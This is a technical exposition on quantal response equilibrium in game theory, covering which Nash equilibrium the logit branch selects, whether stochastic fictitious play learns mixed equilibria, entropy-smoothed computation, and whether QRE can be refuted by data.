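In the pennies game, suppose the payoffs are amounts of money and both players use this summary with a = −1. If Column played Left a fifth of the time, as in the usual mix, Row would value Up at 0.22 and Down at 0.70, because Up would usually pay nothing. Column would have to play Left 39% of the time to make Row indifferent. Row would still play Up half the time, since Column's two actions have the same possible payoffs.

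The weaker requirement also allows choices that maximizing an expected payoff cannot explain, whatever numbers represent the outcomes. Many people prefer $10 for certain to a gamble that pays $10 with probability 89%, $11 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $11 to an 11% chance of $10. A player who gives some weight to the lowest and highest possible payoffs, as well as to the average, can make both choices. If the lowest or highest payoff has any weight, some games have no equilibrium in which everyone best responds to this weighted summary of payoffs, but the logit version of the equilibrium always exists.

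## Which equilibrium survives as the noise shrinks

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the limits of logit QREs as λ grows without bound are Nash equilibria, as with Harsanyi's vanishing shocks. They also proved that in almost all games, starting from pure noise and following the QRE as λ rises selects a single Nash equilibrium.

### The principal branch

A logit QRE satisfies one equation for each free probability, and λ adds one more unknown. For almost all payoffs, the solutions therefore form smooth curves that do not cross or split. At λ = 0, the only solution is that every player mixes evenly over their actions. The curve that begins there, the *principal branch*, cannot stop at a finite λ or return to λ = 0, so it continues to infinite λ and approaches a single Nash equilibrium, which economists call the *limiting logit equilibrium*.

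Any other curve either is a closed loop or joins two of the remaining equilibria, like the other paths in Harsanyi's proof that almost all games have an odd number of equilibria. The number of QREs at a typical value of λ is therefore also odd.

The coordination game has two curves. The table gives the probability of B on each.

| λ | Principal branch | Other curve, lower part | Other curve, upper part |
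|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | – | – |
| 4 | below 0.001 | 0.765 | 0.976 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.694 | above 0.999 |

The curves connect the same equilibria as Harsanyi's paths do. The principal branch leads to both players choosing A. The other curve exists only for λ above about 3.11 and joins the mixed equilibrium to the one where both choose B.

This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem that every regular equilibrium is a limit of disturbed equilibria. Logit noise is one kind of vanishing payoff shock, and once λ is large there is a QRE near each of the three equilibria. But Harsanyi's theorem concerns only small shocks, and the principal branch reaches one equilibrium rather than the others because of where play is when the noise is large.

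Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, obtains a unique branch for any response rule, not only logit, that is sufficiently smooth, makes better actions more likely, and is *cumulative*, meaning that the odds of a worse action against a better one go to zero as λ grows. Regular response functions need not be cumulative. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, gives an example that averages the logit probabilities with equal probabilities for each action. In the pennies game, every action then has a probability of at least 1/4, so Column cannot play Left with its Nash equilibrium probability of 1/5. As λ grows, the probability of Up tends to 3/4 and that of Left to 1/4, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

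The words "almost all" exclude some simple games. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Mixing evenly is a QRE at every λ, but at λ = 2 the curve splits into branches that lead to all three of the game's Nash equilibria. Zhang deals with this in symmetric games by following only the QREs in which both players use the same strategy, which here leads to the mixed equilibrium.

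### A stag hunt with extra copies of Stag

In the *stag hunt*, two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. Stag pays 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always pays 3. Both choosing Stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Hare. In the mixed equilibrium, each chooses Stag with probability 3/4. If s is the probability of Stag, a logit QRE solves

ln(s/(1 − s)) = λ(4s − 3).

The principal branch starts at s = 1/2, where Stag's expected payoff is 2, less than Hare's. As λ rises, the hunters choose Stag less often, which lowers its expected payoff further, and the branch leads to the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. The equilibrium in which both hunt the stag and get 4 lies on a separate curve, which exists only for λ above about 3.59.

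Now suppose that each hunter can hunt the stag from any of k positions, and that the position makes no difference to anyone's payoff. Logit gives each position its own weight, so the total probability of Stag solves

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln k + λ(4s − 3).

With k = 4, the branch starts at s = 4/5. Stag's expected payoff there is 3.2, so Stag is already the better choice, and the branch leads to Stag.

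| λ | Probability of Stag, one position | Probability of Stag, four positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 2 | below 0.01 | 0.95 |

With two positions, the branch still leads to Hare. With three, it starts exactly at the mixed equilibrium, which is another exceptional case.

This is the same problem as the red and blue buses, but the effect is larger. For one commuter, listing the same bus twice changes the choice probabilities, but if the car is faster, the change disappears as λ grows. In the stag hunt, the copies change what each hunter expects the other to do at low λ, and this determines which equilibrium they reach as the noise vanishes. Giving the copies a shared payoff shock would remove the effect in both cases, but the analyst would have to decide which actions count as the same.

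Zhang proves a stronger result for two-player symmetric games. By adding one strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, an analyst can make the branch lead to any strict equilibrium in which both players choose the same action. In Zhang's example, the table gives Row's payoffs, and Column's are the mirror image:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
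| **X** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Y** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Z** | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Without Z, the branch leads to both players choosing X. Adding Z makes it lead to Y instead, even though Z is always worse than Y and no rational player would choose it. If the opponent plays X and Z with probabilities x and z, Z earns 6z − 5x more than X. At λ = 0 the two are equally likely, so Z earns more, and as λ rises from zero the players choose Z more often than X. Z's probability must go to zero because Y dominates it, and X's probability goes to zero too because it is smaller than Z's.

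The limiting logit equilibrium is therefore hard to defend as a theory of what perfectly rational players would do. Such players should not care whether an action is listed once or four times, or whether the list includes an action nobody would choose.

The selection is more plausible as a theory of people who begin by choosing almost at random and become more precise together. Zhang notes that estimates of λ usually rise during an experiment, and cites a 1990 study by Cooper and co-authors in which dominated strategies appeared to influence which equilibrium subjects reached. If people do begin by spreading their choices over the list of actions, what is on the list should affect which equilibrium they reach. But this defense depends on an empirical claim about where people begin, and hunters who initially think of their choice as "stag or hare" will not begin by choosing stag with probability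 4/5 just because there are four ways to approach it.

### Coordination games with two actions

In the stag hunt, the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which the small correlated errors in Carlsson and van Damme's model also select. For some years researchers believed that the branch led to the risk-dominant equilibrium in every coordination game with two players and two actions. Turocy (2005) stated this as a result in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*. Zhang found a mistake in the proof, which in effect covered only games where both players' best responses to an evenly mixing opponent belong to the same equilibrium.

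Suppose the two pure equilibria are that both players choose A and that both choose B. At each equilibrium, a player who switches while the other does not loses some payoff. An equilibrium is *risk dominant* if the product of the two players' losses is larger there than at the other equilibrium. For symmetric games, this agrees with the earlier definition.

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, characterize the selection without assuming logit. They require a regular response function that is the same for both players, depends only on payoff differences and does not favor an action because of its label. The player with the larger difference in expected payoffs then chooses the better action more often.

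Let p* and q* be the probabilities with which Row and Column choose A in the mixed equilibrium. Let R be the sum of Row's two losses and C the sum of Column's. Apart from ties, their result is that the branch leads to A if

p* + q* < 1 and R(1/2 − q*) + C(1/2 − p*) > 0,

and to B if both inequalities are reversed. The first inequality means that the equilibrium at A is risk dominant. In the second, R(1/2 − q*) is the amount by which A is ahead for Row when Column mixes evenly, and C(1/2 − p*) is the same for Column when Row mixes evenly. If the inequalities point in different directions, symmetry alone does not settle the matter.

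Zhang's proof arrives at the same conditions and shows why there are two. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of playing A along the branch. The second inequality makes p + q rise above 1 as the branch leaves the even mix. To reach B or the mixed equilibrium, the branch would have to come back through p + q = 1.

At such a point, Row would choose A exactly as often as Column chose B. A's lead for Row would then equal its deficit for Column, so the two leads would sum to zero. If Row is the one who favors A, p lies between 1/2 and p*. Along the line p + q = 1, the sum of the leads is linear in p. It equals R(1/2 − q*) + C(1/2 − p*) at p = 1/2, and R(1 − p* − q*) at p = p*. Both values are positive, so the sum is positive everywhere in between. The same argument works if Column is the one who favors A. The branch therefore stays where p + q is above 1, and the only Nash equilibrium there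 is the one at A.

In the following game, the two inequalities disagree:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

The products of the losses are 9 at A and 12 at B, so B is risk dominant, but the logit branch leads to A. Against an evenly mixing opponent, Row prefers A by 3, while Column prefers B by only 1.5. At λ = 0.3, Row therefore already plays A 68% of the time, while Column still plays it 45% of the time. At λ = 0.5, Row plays A 84% of the time. A is better for Column too once Row plays it more than 80% of the time, so both players move to A as λ increases further.

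Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, confirm that the selected equilibrium need not be risk dominant. They also find an exact rule for the model that replaces entropy with the sum of the logarithms of a player's probabilities. In that model, the branch leads to the equilibrium where the square roots of the players' losses have the larger sum. In the game above, this is A, where the sum is 3 + 1 = 4, compared with √3 + 2 ≈ 3.73 at B. In the thesis, Zhang compares six kinds of noise, including logit and probit, and finds that the kind of noise hardly affects the boundary between the two outcomes.

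The selected equilibrium does depend on the units of payoff. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by 10 leaves Column's preferences over uncertain prospects, the Nash equilibria and the risk-dominant equilibrium unchanged. But Column now prefers B by 15 when Row mixes evenly, so both inequalities point to B, and the branch leads there. Using a common λ means treating one unit of Row's payoff as comparable to one unit of Column's. This makes sense if both are playing for dollars and respond to them alike, but not if the payoffs represent only each player's own attitude to risk.

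In larger games, the branch can be hard to predict even when everything is symmetric. Zhang gives a game with three actions and these payoffs to Row:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **Y** | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **Z** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

As the noise shrinks, the branch leads to Y, even though X is the best response to any opponent who plays X at least half the time, a property that many other selection methods favor. Z is the best response to an opponent who mixes evenly, so at first Z becomes more common. This raises the payoff to Y more than the payoff to X, and as X grows rare, Y overtakes Z.

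### A weakly dominated action can keep half the probability

Since every action has positive probability in a logit QRE, one might expect the limit to be trembling-hand perfect. It need not be. In the T/B game, where T weakly dominates B, Column gets 1 from L and 0 from R, so he plays R with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ)). T is ahead of B by exactly this probability. Logit multiplies the lead by λ, so Row plays T with probability

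1/(1 + exp(−λ/(1 + exp(λ)))).

As λ grows, λ/(1 + exp(λ)) tends to zero, so the probability that Row plays T tends to 1/2. It is 0.567 at λ = 1, 0.508 at λ = 5 and 0.5001 at λ = 10. The limit therefore differs from the game's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, in which Row always plays T. As with other shocks that have a finite mean, Column's mistakes become rare faster than Row's noise shrinks.

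This can change the outcome of a game as well as the probabilities off the path of play. In another of Zhang's examples, one player decides whether to pay 1 to benefit the other, who decides whether to punish nonpayment. Punishing imposes a fine but costs the punisher 1 and brings no gain, so it is weakly dominated. With a fine of 5, the branch still leads to an equilibrium in which the first player always pays and the second would punish nonpayment with probability 1/2. As payment becomes almost certain, the expected cost of being ready to punish vanishes faster than the noise, just as T's lead does. With a fine of 4, the branch leads to no payment and no punishment.

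Hou cites a 2024 variant of logit QRE by Cao, Chen and Dang that does lead to a perfect equilibrium. Zhang reports that in games with several stages, the limit of McKelvey and Palfrey's agent version of QRE is generically a *sequential equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each player's choices are optimal at every decision point, including those that play never reaches, given suitable beliefs about what happened before.

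### Tracing the branch on a computer

Raising λ in small steps and solving the equations again from the last solution works only if the branch has no turning points. At a turning point, λ must fall for a while before it can rise again. If λ keeps rising instead, the nearest solution disappears, and the program jumps to another part of the branch or to a different curve.

Even a game with a single Nash equilibrium can have several QREs at intermediate λ, as *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) finds in prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −0.1 and the defector gets 8. This game has one logit QRE at λ = 1, three at λ = 2, and one at λ = 50. In one of the three at λ = 2, each player cooperates about 15% of the time. In the other two, one player cooperates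 about 42% of the time and the other about 1%, since cooperating with someone who nearly always defects lowers a player's payoff only slightly.

Turocy's method treats λ as one more unknown and measures progress by distance along the curve, so it can go around turning points. Bland and Turocy describe the steps:

1. Start at λ = 0, where everyone mixes evenly.
2. Compute the direction of the curve from the derivatives of the equilibrium equations, and take a step in that direction.
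3. The new point lies slightly off the curve, so correct it with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated linear approximation.
4. If the correction was easy, take a longer step next time. If it was slow or failed, go back and take a shorter one.

The program Gambit uses this method. Because the branch reaches a Nash equilibrium only at infinite λ, Gambit stops when no player could gain more than a small fraction of the game's payoff range by switching strategies.

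Most of the computing time goes into expected payoffs and their derivatives. Because every action has positive probability, the program must use every cell of the payoff table, which has 100,000 cells with five players and ten actions each. The derivatives usually take longer than the payoffs themselves, because they describe how the expected payoff of each action changes with every other player's probabilities. With two players, the derivatives are entries in the payoff table and need no extra work.

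Two-player games are therefore much easier than their size suggests. Bland and Turocy trace the branch for an auction with two bidders, each with 50 private types and 100 possible bids, in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer. For larger games they suggest using approximate derivatives, which make each step quicker to compute but shorter. The method is not guaranteed to be fast for games in general, because following the branch to its end finds a Nash equilibrium, which computer scientists believe is hard in the worst case. Finding all the other curves is at least as difficult, since even deciding whether a game has a second Nash equilibrium is NP-complete.

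For games with several stages, Hou works with the sequences of actions a player can take instead of listing complete plans. The number of sequences grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree. Each point on Hou's path still corresponds to a logit QRE defined on complete plans.

Hou's method can also start from any mix that gives every plan positive probability, by multiplying each plan's logit weight by its starting probability. In the stag hunt, a starting probability s₀ for Stag changes the equation to

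ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(s₀/(1 − s₀)) + λ(4s − 3).

With s₀ = 4/5, this is the equation for four copies of Stag. The path leads to Stag if the starting probability of Stag is above 3/4 and to Hare if it is below. Varying the starting probability is therefore useful for finding several equilibria, but a theorist who wants to select one needs to justify starting from the even mix.

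## Whether players can learn a mixed equilibrium when payoffs are noisy

With payoff shocks, almost every type strictly prefers the action it takes in a mixed equilibrium, provided its expectations are already correct. But players who start with wrong expectations may not correct them, and play may not return to the equilibrium after a disturbance. Whether either happens depends on how the players learn. At the middle equilibrium of the disturbed coordination game, for example, a small error about what the other player will do is enough to move almost every type to the same action.

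### Fictitious play

The oldest model of learning in games is *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, assumes those frequencies are the probabilities for the next round, and plays a best response. Players can start with made-up counts that represent their initial beliefs. If Row has seen Left in 30 of 100 rounds of the pennies game, she expects 1.2 from Up and 0.7 from Down, so she plays Up.

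Miyasawa proved in 1961 that the observed frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium when two players have two actions each. In the pennies game, the frequencies approach 1/2 for Up and 1/5 for Left. But Row's behavior does not settle down, because she plays Up whenever the frequency of Left is above 1/5 and Down whenever it is below.

Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, argue that convergence of the frequencies of players' actions is too weak a sign that they have learned to mix. One objection is that the players' actions can be closely linked over time even though they choose independently. Suppose two players each get 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match, and each starts as if the other had chosen X once and Y one and a half times. Both then choose X in the first round, Y in the second, and keep alternating together. Their frequencies approach one half,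 as in the mixed equilibrium, but they get 0 in every round, whereas the equilibrium would give each of them 1/2 on average.

Fudenberg and Kreps therefore require the probabilities with which players intend to choose their actions to converge. They show that these probabilities can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and that they do converge to any given Nash equilibrium under some learning rule that resembles fictitious play in the long run. For a mixed equilibrium, though, the theorist has to build the equilibrium into the rule. In one of their constructions, players believe that the opponent is mixing in the equilibrium proportions until the evidence against this is overwhelming. While they believe this, they are indifferent among the actions in their own equilibrium mix, and they choose those actions in the equilibrium proportions "for no positive reason at all".

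### Adding payoff shocks

To remove this arbitrariness, Fudenberg and Kreps give each player new private shocks in every round, as in Harsanyi's disturbed games. In this process, called *stochastic fictitious play*, each player still expects the opponent to follow the observed frequencies, but chooses the action with the highest sum of expected payoff and shock. The intended probabilities now change smoothly with the observed frequencies, so if the frequencies converge, behavior does too.

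Let p and q be the frequencies of Up and Left over the first t rounds, and let P(q) and Q(p) be the probabilities with which Row and Column choose Up and Left in response. The next round makes up 1/(t + 1) of the new average, so the expected change in p is

(P(q) − p)/(t + 1),

and the expected change in q has the same form. As t grows, the steps become tiny and the luck of individual rounds averages out. The frequencies then behave much like the solutions of

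dp/ds = P(q) − p

dq/ds = Q(p) − q,

where s increases by 1 each time the number of rounds grows by a factor of about 2.7. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, call this process the *perturbed best response dynamic*. The frequencies always move towards the current noisy best response, and they stay put only at an equilibrium of the disturbed game.

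### The two running games

In the coordination game with uniform shocks, suppose both players have chosen B with frequency π. Each responds by choosing B with probability 1/2 + (3π − 2)/(2ε), which has slope 3/(2ε). If π differs from its value at the middle equilibrium by a small amount z, then

dz/ds = (3/(2ε) − 1)z.

The gap grows if the slope is above 1, which is true for every ε below 1.5. Since the middle equilibrium exists only for ε below 1, play always moves away from it. At ε = 0.1 the slope is 15, so if B's past frequency is one percentage point too high, each player's probability of choosing B rises by 15 points. With very large shocks, at ε = 3, the game has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose B a third of the time. The slope there is 1/2, so play returns to it.

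In the pennies game, let x and y be the distances of p and q from their equilibrium values. Near the equilibrium,

dx/ds = −x + 5y/(2ε)

dy/ds = −y − x/ε.

The eigenvalues of this system are −1 ± i√(5/(2ε²)). The imaginary part makes play circle the equilibrium, and the negative real part makes the circles shrink. At ε = 0.1, each circuit reduces the distance to the equilibrium by about a third.

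Fudenberg and Kreps prove that stochastic fictitious play converges with probability one, from any initial beliefs, in every two-player, two-action game whose only equilibrium is mixed. The shocks must satisfy mild conditions, such as being small enough that both actions remain in use. The proof uses a quantity that falls along every path of the differential equations. For the pennies game with uniform shocks, this quantity is 2x² + 5y² near the equilibrium. Its derivative is −2(2x² + 5y²), because the terms that make play circle cancel out.

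*Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1999) extends the result to two-by-two games with several equilibria. If the disturbed game has finitely many equilibria, play converges to one of them with probability one. The probability that it converges to a *linearly unstable* equilibrium, where some eigenvalue has a positive real part, is zero. Players of the coordination game will therefore settle on A or B, depending on their initial beliefs and on chance in the early rounds, and never on the mix.

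Convergence can still be very slow. Near the equilibrium of the pennies game at ε = 0.1, chance makes the observed frequency of Left after t rounds vary with a standard deviation of about 0.36/√t, and Row's probability of playing Up varies 25 times as much. After 10,000 rounds, her probability of playing Up is typically off by about nine percentage points. Reducing this error to one point takes about a million rounds. Experiments are far shorter, so the theorem cannot by itself explain why subjects would play in the equilibrium proportions.

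### How far players move at a time

The differential equations describe gradual adjustment. Players might instead respond in each round only to the opponent's probabilities in the previous round. In the pennies game, this multiplies a small displacement from the equilibrium by about 1.58/ε per round, so play moves away from the equilibrium whenever ε is below 1.58. At ε = 0.1, play ends up cycling through Up-Right, Down-Right, Down-Left and Up-Left. Column then plays Left half the time, so even the average frequencies don't match the equilibrium.

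In an intermediate case, each player's probabilities move a fixed fraction of the way towards the noisy best response in every round. This could describe two large populations in which only that fraction of people reconsider their choice each round. By the calculation above, play then returns to the equilibrium only if the fraction is below 4ε²/(5 + 2ε²).

| Shock size ε | Largest fraction that allows convergence | Rounds until the step in fictitious play is smaller |
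|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 125 |
| 0.01 | 0.00008 | 12,500 |

Smaller shocks make the responses steeper, so players have to adjust more slowly to avoid overshooting. Fictitious play always becomes slow enough eventually, because its step of 1/(t + 1) shrinks to zero. But with that step, players give the first round as much weight as the latest one. People who pay more attention to recent rounds have a step that does not shrink, and with small shocks they may keep circling the equilibrium.

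### Games in which play never settles

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail when each player has three actions. In a standard version of his game, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Row gets 1 if both choose the same action. Column gets 1 if he chooses the action after Row's, with 1 coming after 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

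Suppose both players are choosing 1. Column eventually moves to 2, Row follows, Column moves to 3, Row follows again, and the cycle repeats. Because each player responds to the whole history, each run must last long enough to outweigh the earlier ones. The increase in length from one run to the next settles at about 47%, so the frequencies never converge.

In Shapley's game, payoff shocks help players learn the mixed equilibrium only if the shocks are large. With logit noise, where a higher λ means smaller shocks, the largest real part of any eigenvalue at the equilibrium is λ/6 − 1, so play moves away from the equilibrium whenever λ is above 6. Fudenberg and Kreps only conjectured that play would fail to converge in a version of this game with shocks, but Hofbauer and Sandholm consider it clear that play can fail to converge.

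With three players, convergence is not guaranteed even if each player has only two actions. In James Jordan's version of matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. With a payoff of 1 for success and uniform shocks, play moves away from the only equilibrium if ε is below 1/2. Benaïm and Hirsch prove that stochastic fictitious play almost certainly fails to converge in this game for a broad range of payoffs, provided the shocks are not too large.

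In the pennies game, if Row plays Up too often, Column's response leads her to play it less, which counteracts her original deviation. In Shapley's game, if Row plays 1 too often, Column shifts to 2 and Row then does the same, so her deviation moves to a different action instead of being counteracted. Play spirals outwards if the players' responses are steep enough.

### When the distribution of the shocks matters

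In a two-by-two game with small payoff shocks, whether the mixed equilibrium is stable, meaning that play returns to it after a small displacement, depends only on the payoffs and not on the distribution of the shocks. Ellison and Fudenberg (2000), in *Learning purified mixed equilibria*, study a smoothed form of fictitious play and find that when each player has three actions, stability often depends on that distribution too.

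This can happen in a variation on Shapley's game. Row still gets 1 for matching. Column now gets 0 if he matches her, 1.1 if he is one step ahead and 0.9 if he is one step behind. The only equilibrium is again for both players to mix evenly. If both players have independent logit shocks, play moves away from this equilibrium when λ is above about 35. With small shocks, play instead returns to the equilibrium if each player's shocks to actions 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.75, as in a nested logit model, and the shock to action 3 is independent.

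This result limits what Harsanyi's theorem can explain about behavior. An analyst can predict the equilibrium frequencies without knowing the distribution of the shocks, but may need to know that distribution to predict whether people would learn the equilibrium.

Ellison and Fudenberg find that learning can justify some complicated mixed equilibria. If the players' interests are strictly opposed, equilibria in which both use all three actions are generically stable. The working-paper version, *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* (Ellison and Fudenberg 1998), describes the shocks as small lasting differences between people in a large population. It also reports that mixed equilibria of symmetric games are generically unstable under a "balanced perturbation" condition.

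### Classes of games with convergence

Hofbauer and Sandholm look for games in which play converges whatever the distribution of the shocks and however many actions there are. They require that the shocks can be arbitrarily large and have a smooth enough distribution. Their work covers these classes:

| Class | Defining property | Where play goes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum games | One player's gain is the other's loss | The only equilibrium of the disturbed game |
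| Symmetric games with an interior ESS | A mix of all the actions earns more against any slightly different mix than that mix earns against itself | The only equilibrium of the disturbed game |
| Potential games | All players get the same payoff, apart from differences that do not affect incentives | Some equilibrium, usually not a mixed one |
| Supermodular games | Choosing a higher action makes higher actions more attractive to others | Some equilibrium, from almost every starting point |

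ESS stands for *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a concept from biology. The pennies game is equivalent to a zero-sum game once Column's payoffs are rescaled, and the coordination game is a potential game.

The proofs for the first three classes rely on a theorem by Hofbauer and Sandholm, which shows that the choices resulting from any payoff shocks of this kind maximize expected payoff minus a term that depends only on the choice probabilities. Logit choices, for example, maximize expected payoff plus entropy. In a zero-sum game, one can then add up how much each player could gain, after subtracting this term, by moving from the current frequencies to the noisy best response. This sum falls along every path and reaches zero only at the equilibrium.

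The ESS result applies only when everyone belongs to a single population. In the mixed equilibrium of van Damme's game of tough and weak players, each player is tough with probability 0.6. If one population plays among itself and more than 60% are tough, being weak pays more and the tough share falls back. But if members of one population always meet members of another, with the same payoffs and shocks, a tough share slightly above 60% in one population lowers the tough share in the other, which raises the first population's share further. When the shocks are small, one population ends up tough and the other weak.

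Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, cite a result of Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins for games in which the players have two separate roles. Stochastic fictitious play converges to an equilibrium that uses every action, whatever the shocks, only if the game is essentially zero-sum. In other games, such as the variation on Shapley's game, it can converge for particular shocks but not for all of them.

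The same article also studies large populations whose members reconsider their actions one at a time, at random moments, with new shocks each time. Its convergence results cover *stable games*, in which people who switch to an action make it less attractive relative to the one they left, as when drivers choose between congested roads. Such games can have stable mixed equilibria without being zero-sum, because a driver's payoff depends on what others in the same population do.

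A finite population of this kind never settles completely, because chance will eventually take it to every possible state. In the long run, however, a large population spends nearly all its time close to stable equilibria. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, report a sharper result by Lawrence Blume for two-by-two coordination games. If the shocks are independent and identically distributed, the population spends most of its time near the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in the coordination game means nearly everyone chooses A.

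### Computing equilibria with an entropy term

Computer scientists use the same smoothing to calculate equilibria. They add entropy, with weight 1/λ, to each player's expected payoff and solve the resulting game, whose Nash equilibria are the logit QREs of the original. Tatarenko and Etesami (2025), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex*, use an earlier result about how close this comes to a Nash equilibrium. If no player has more than n actions, nobody can gain more than

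ln(n)/λ

by deviating. The bound holds because the entropy of a choice among n actions lies between 0 and ln(n), so the entropy term can never make a larger payoff loss worthwhile.

The bound limits how much a player can gain by switching strategies, but the probabilities may be much further from equilibrium. In the pennies game at λ = 5, it guarantees that neither player can gain more than 0.139. The actual gains are about 0.04 for Row and 0.06 for Column, yet Row plays Up 63% of the time instead of the equilibrium 50%. To guarantee a gain of at most 0.01, λ must be at least 69. The logit responses are then so steep that a program moving a fixed fraction of the way towards them each round converges only if the fraction is below about 0.1%.

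Tatarenko and Etesami consider two-player games and some larger games in which each player's payoff is a sum over pairwise interactions. They turn the equilibrium conditions into a set of quantities to minimize, and prove that a point where all their gradients are zero is an equilibrium of the smoothed game. Their two heuristic algorithms search for such a point, with no guarantee of finding one quickly. Adding entropy does not remove the difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium precisely.

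Gui and Taşkesen replace entropy with a more general term. Their players do not know how the shocks to different actions are related, and they assume the relation that makes the average payoff from the best action as high as possible. The equilibria are again the Nash equilibria of a smoothed game, and Gui and Taşkesen provide a convergent numerical routine for it. Logit is a special case, and other shock distributions can give some actions probability zero.

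Another approach is to learn an equilibrium other than Nash. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that learn to play multi-stage games in which the players' interests may partly conflict. Its algorithm aims to find a form of QRE in which players are also risk-averse. Mazumdar and co-authors had already shown that such equilibria are tractable to compute if the players are imprecise and risk-averse enough.

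Gonzales and colleagues bound the algorithm's *regret*, a measure of its cumulative shortfall. Over K episodes, one part of the bound grows roughly as √K, so its average per episode goes to zero as K increases. Another part, due to errors in approximating the equilibrium and the risks at each stage, grows in proportion to K. They also prove that a small error in the estimated payoffs changes the computed strategies only slightly, whereas it can change a Nash equilibrium abruptly. In their tests, the resulting agents did about as well as Nash-based agents with the partners they had trained with, and much better with unfamiliar partners. The solution approaches a Nash equilibrium only as both the noise and the aversion to risk vanish.

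## Can quantal response equilibrium be refuted by data?

QRE often fits experimental data closely where Nash equilibrium does not. A close fit supports a theory only if the theory would have failed to fit some other data. Haile and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the payoff shocks, QRE can fit any choice frequencies in any single game.

### Shocks that fit anything

The theorem covers every finite game and every profile that gives each action a positive probability. Some QRE matches the profile exactly even if the analyst accepts either of these restrictions on a player's shocks, which must also have mean zero:

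- The shocks to different actions are independent, but may have different distributions.
- The shocks to different actions all have the same distribution, but may depend on one another.

Even when shocks must be independent, they can make a player choose the worse action most of the time. Suppose two actions pay 1 and 2. The better action has no shock, while the worse one has a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so its mean shock is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0. When the shock is +2, the worse action is worth 3, so the player chooses it 90% of the time. Similar shocks can produce any target frequency for any payoff gap, because a rare large loss can offset frequent gains. Continuous distributions can produce the same probabilities.

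If the shocks must instead have the same distribution, let the better action's shock be uniform on [−10, 10]. The worse action's shock is 2 higher, unless that would take it above 10, in which case it is 18 lower. This shock is also uniform on [−10, 10], but the player again chooses the worse action 90% of the time, because its shock is 2 higher that often.

The same trick works in games because players in a QRE respond to one another's actual frequencies. Suppose that in the pennies game Row plays Up 10% of the time and Column plays Left 30% of the time. Up earns Row 1.2 and Down earns 0.7, while Left earns Column 0.9 and Right earns 0.1, so both players usually choose the worse action. These frequencies are still a QRE if Row's shock to Down is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise, and Column's shock to Right is +1 with probability 0.7 and −7/3 otherwise. Running more rounds would not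 make QRE refutable, since the analyst can find shocks to match whatever frequencies emerge.

### What the usual assumptions rule out

Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applications impose both restrictions by assuming that a player's shocks are independent and identically distributed. This assumption rules out both tricks. With two actions, each shock is equally likely to be the larger, so the player must choose the better action at least half the time. The axioms of regular QRE, one of which requires that better actions be more likely, give the same limits without reference to shocks.

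In the pennies game, these axioms imply the bounds derived earlier, with Up between 0.5 and 1 and Left between 0.2 and 0.5. This rectangle covers 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, of the unit square of possible profiles. These bounds cannot be tightened, because every point inside the rectangle is a logit QRE if the players can have different precisions. For example, Up at 0.9 and Left at 0.4 require λ = 2.20 for Row and 0.51 for Column.

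| Assumption | Profiles allowed in the pennies game |
|---|---|
| Independent shocks with any distributions | All interior profiles |
| Identically distributed shocks with any dependence | All interior profiles |
| Regular response functions | 15% of the square |
| Logit with the same λ for both players | A curve inside that 15% |
| Nash equilibrium | One point |

How much regularity rules out depends on the game. If the 4 in the payoff table were a 1, the rectangle would shrink to the single point where both players mix evenly, so data could not distinguish regular QRE from Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, regularity only requires each player to cooperate less than half the time. In the coordination game, if both players choose B with the same probability, regularity rules out probabilities between 1/2 and 2/3.

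Games with more actions offer stricter tests. The other players' behavior determines how a player's K actions rank by expected payoff, and only 1/K! of the player's possible mixes rank the actions' probabilities in that order. The allowed region therefore covers at most 1/K! of all profiles, or 1/6 with three actions and 1/120 with five.

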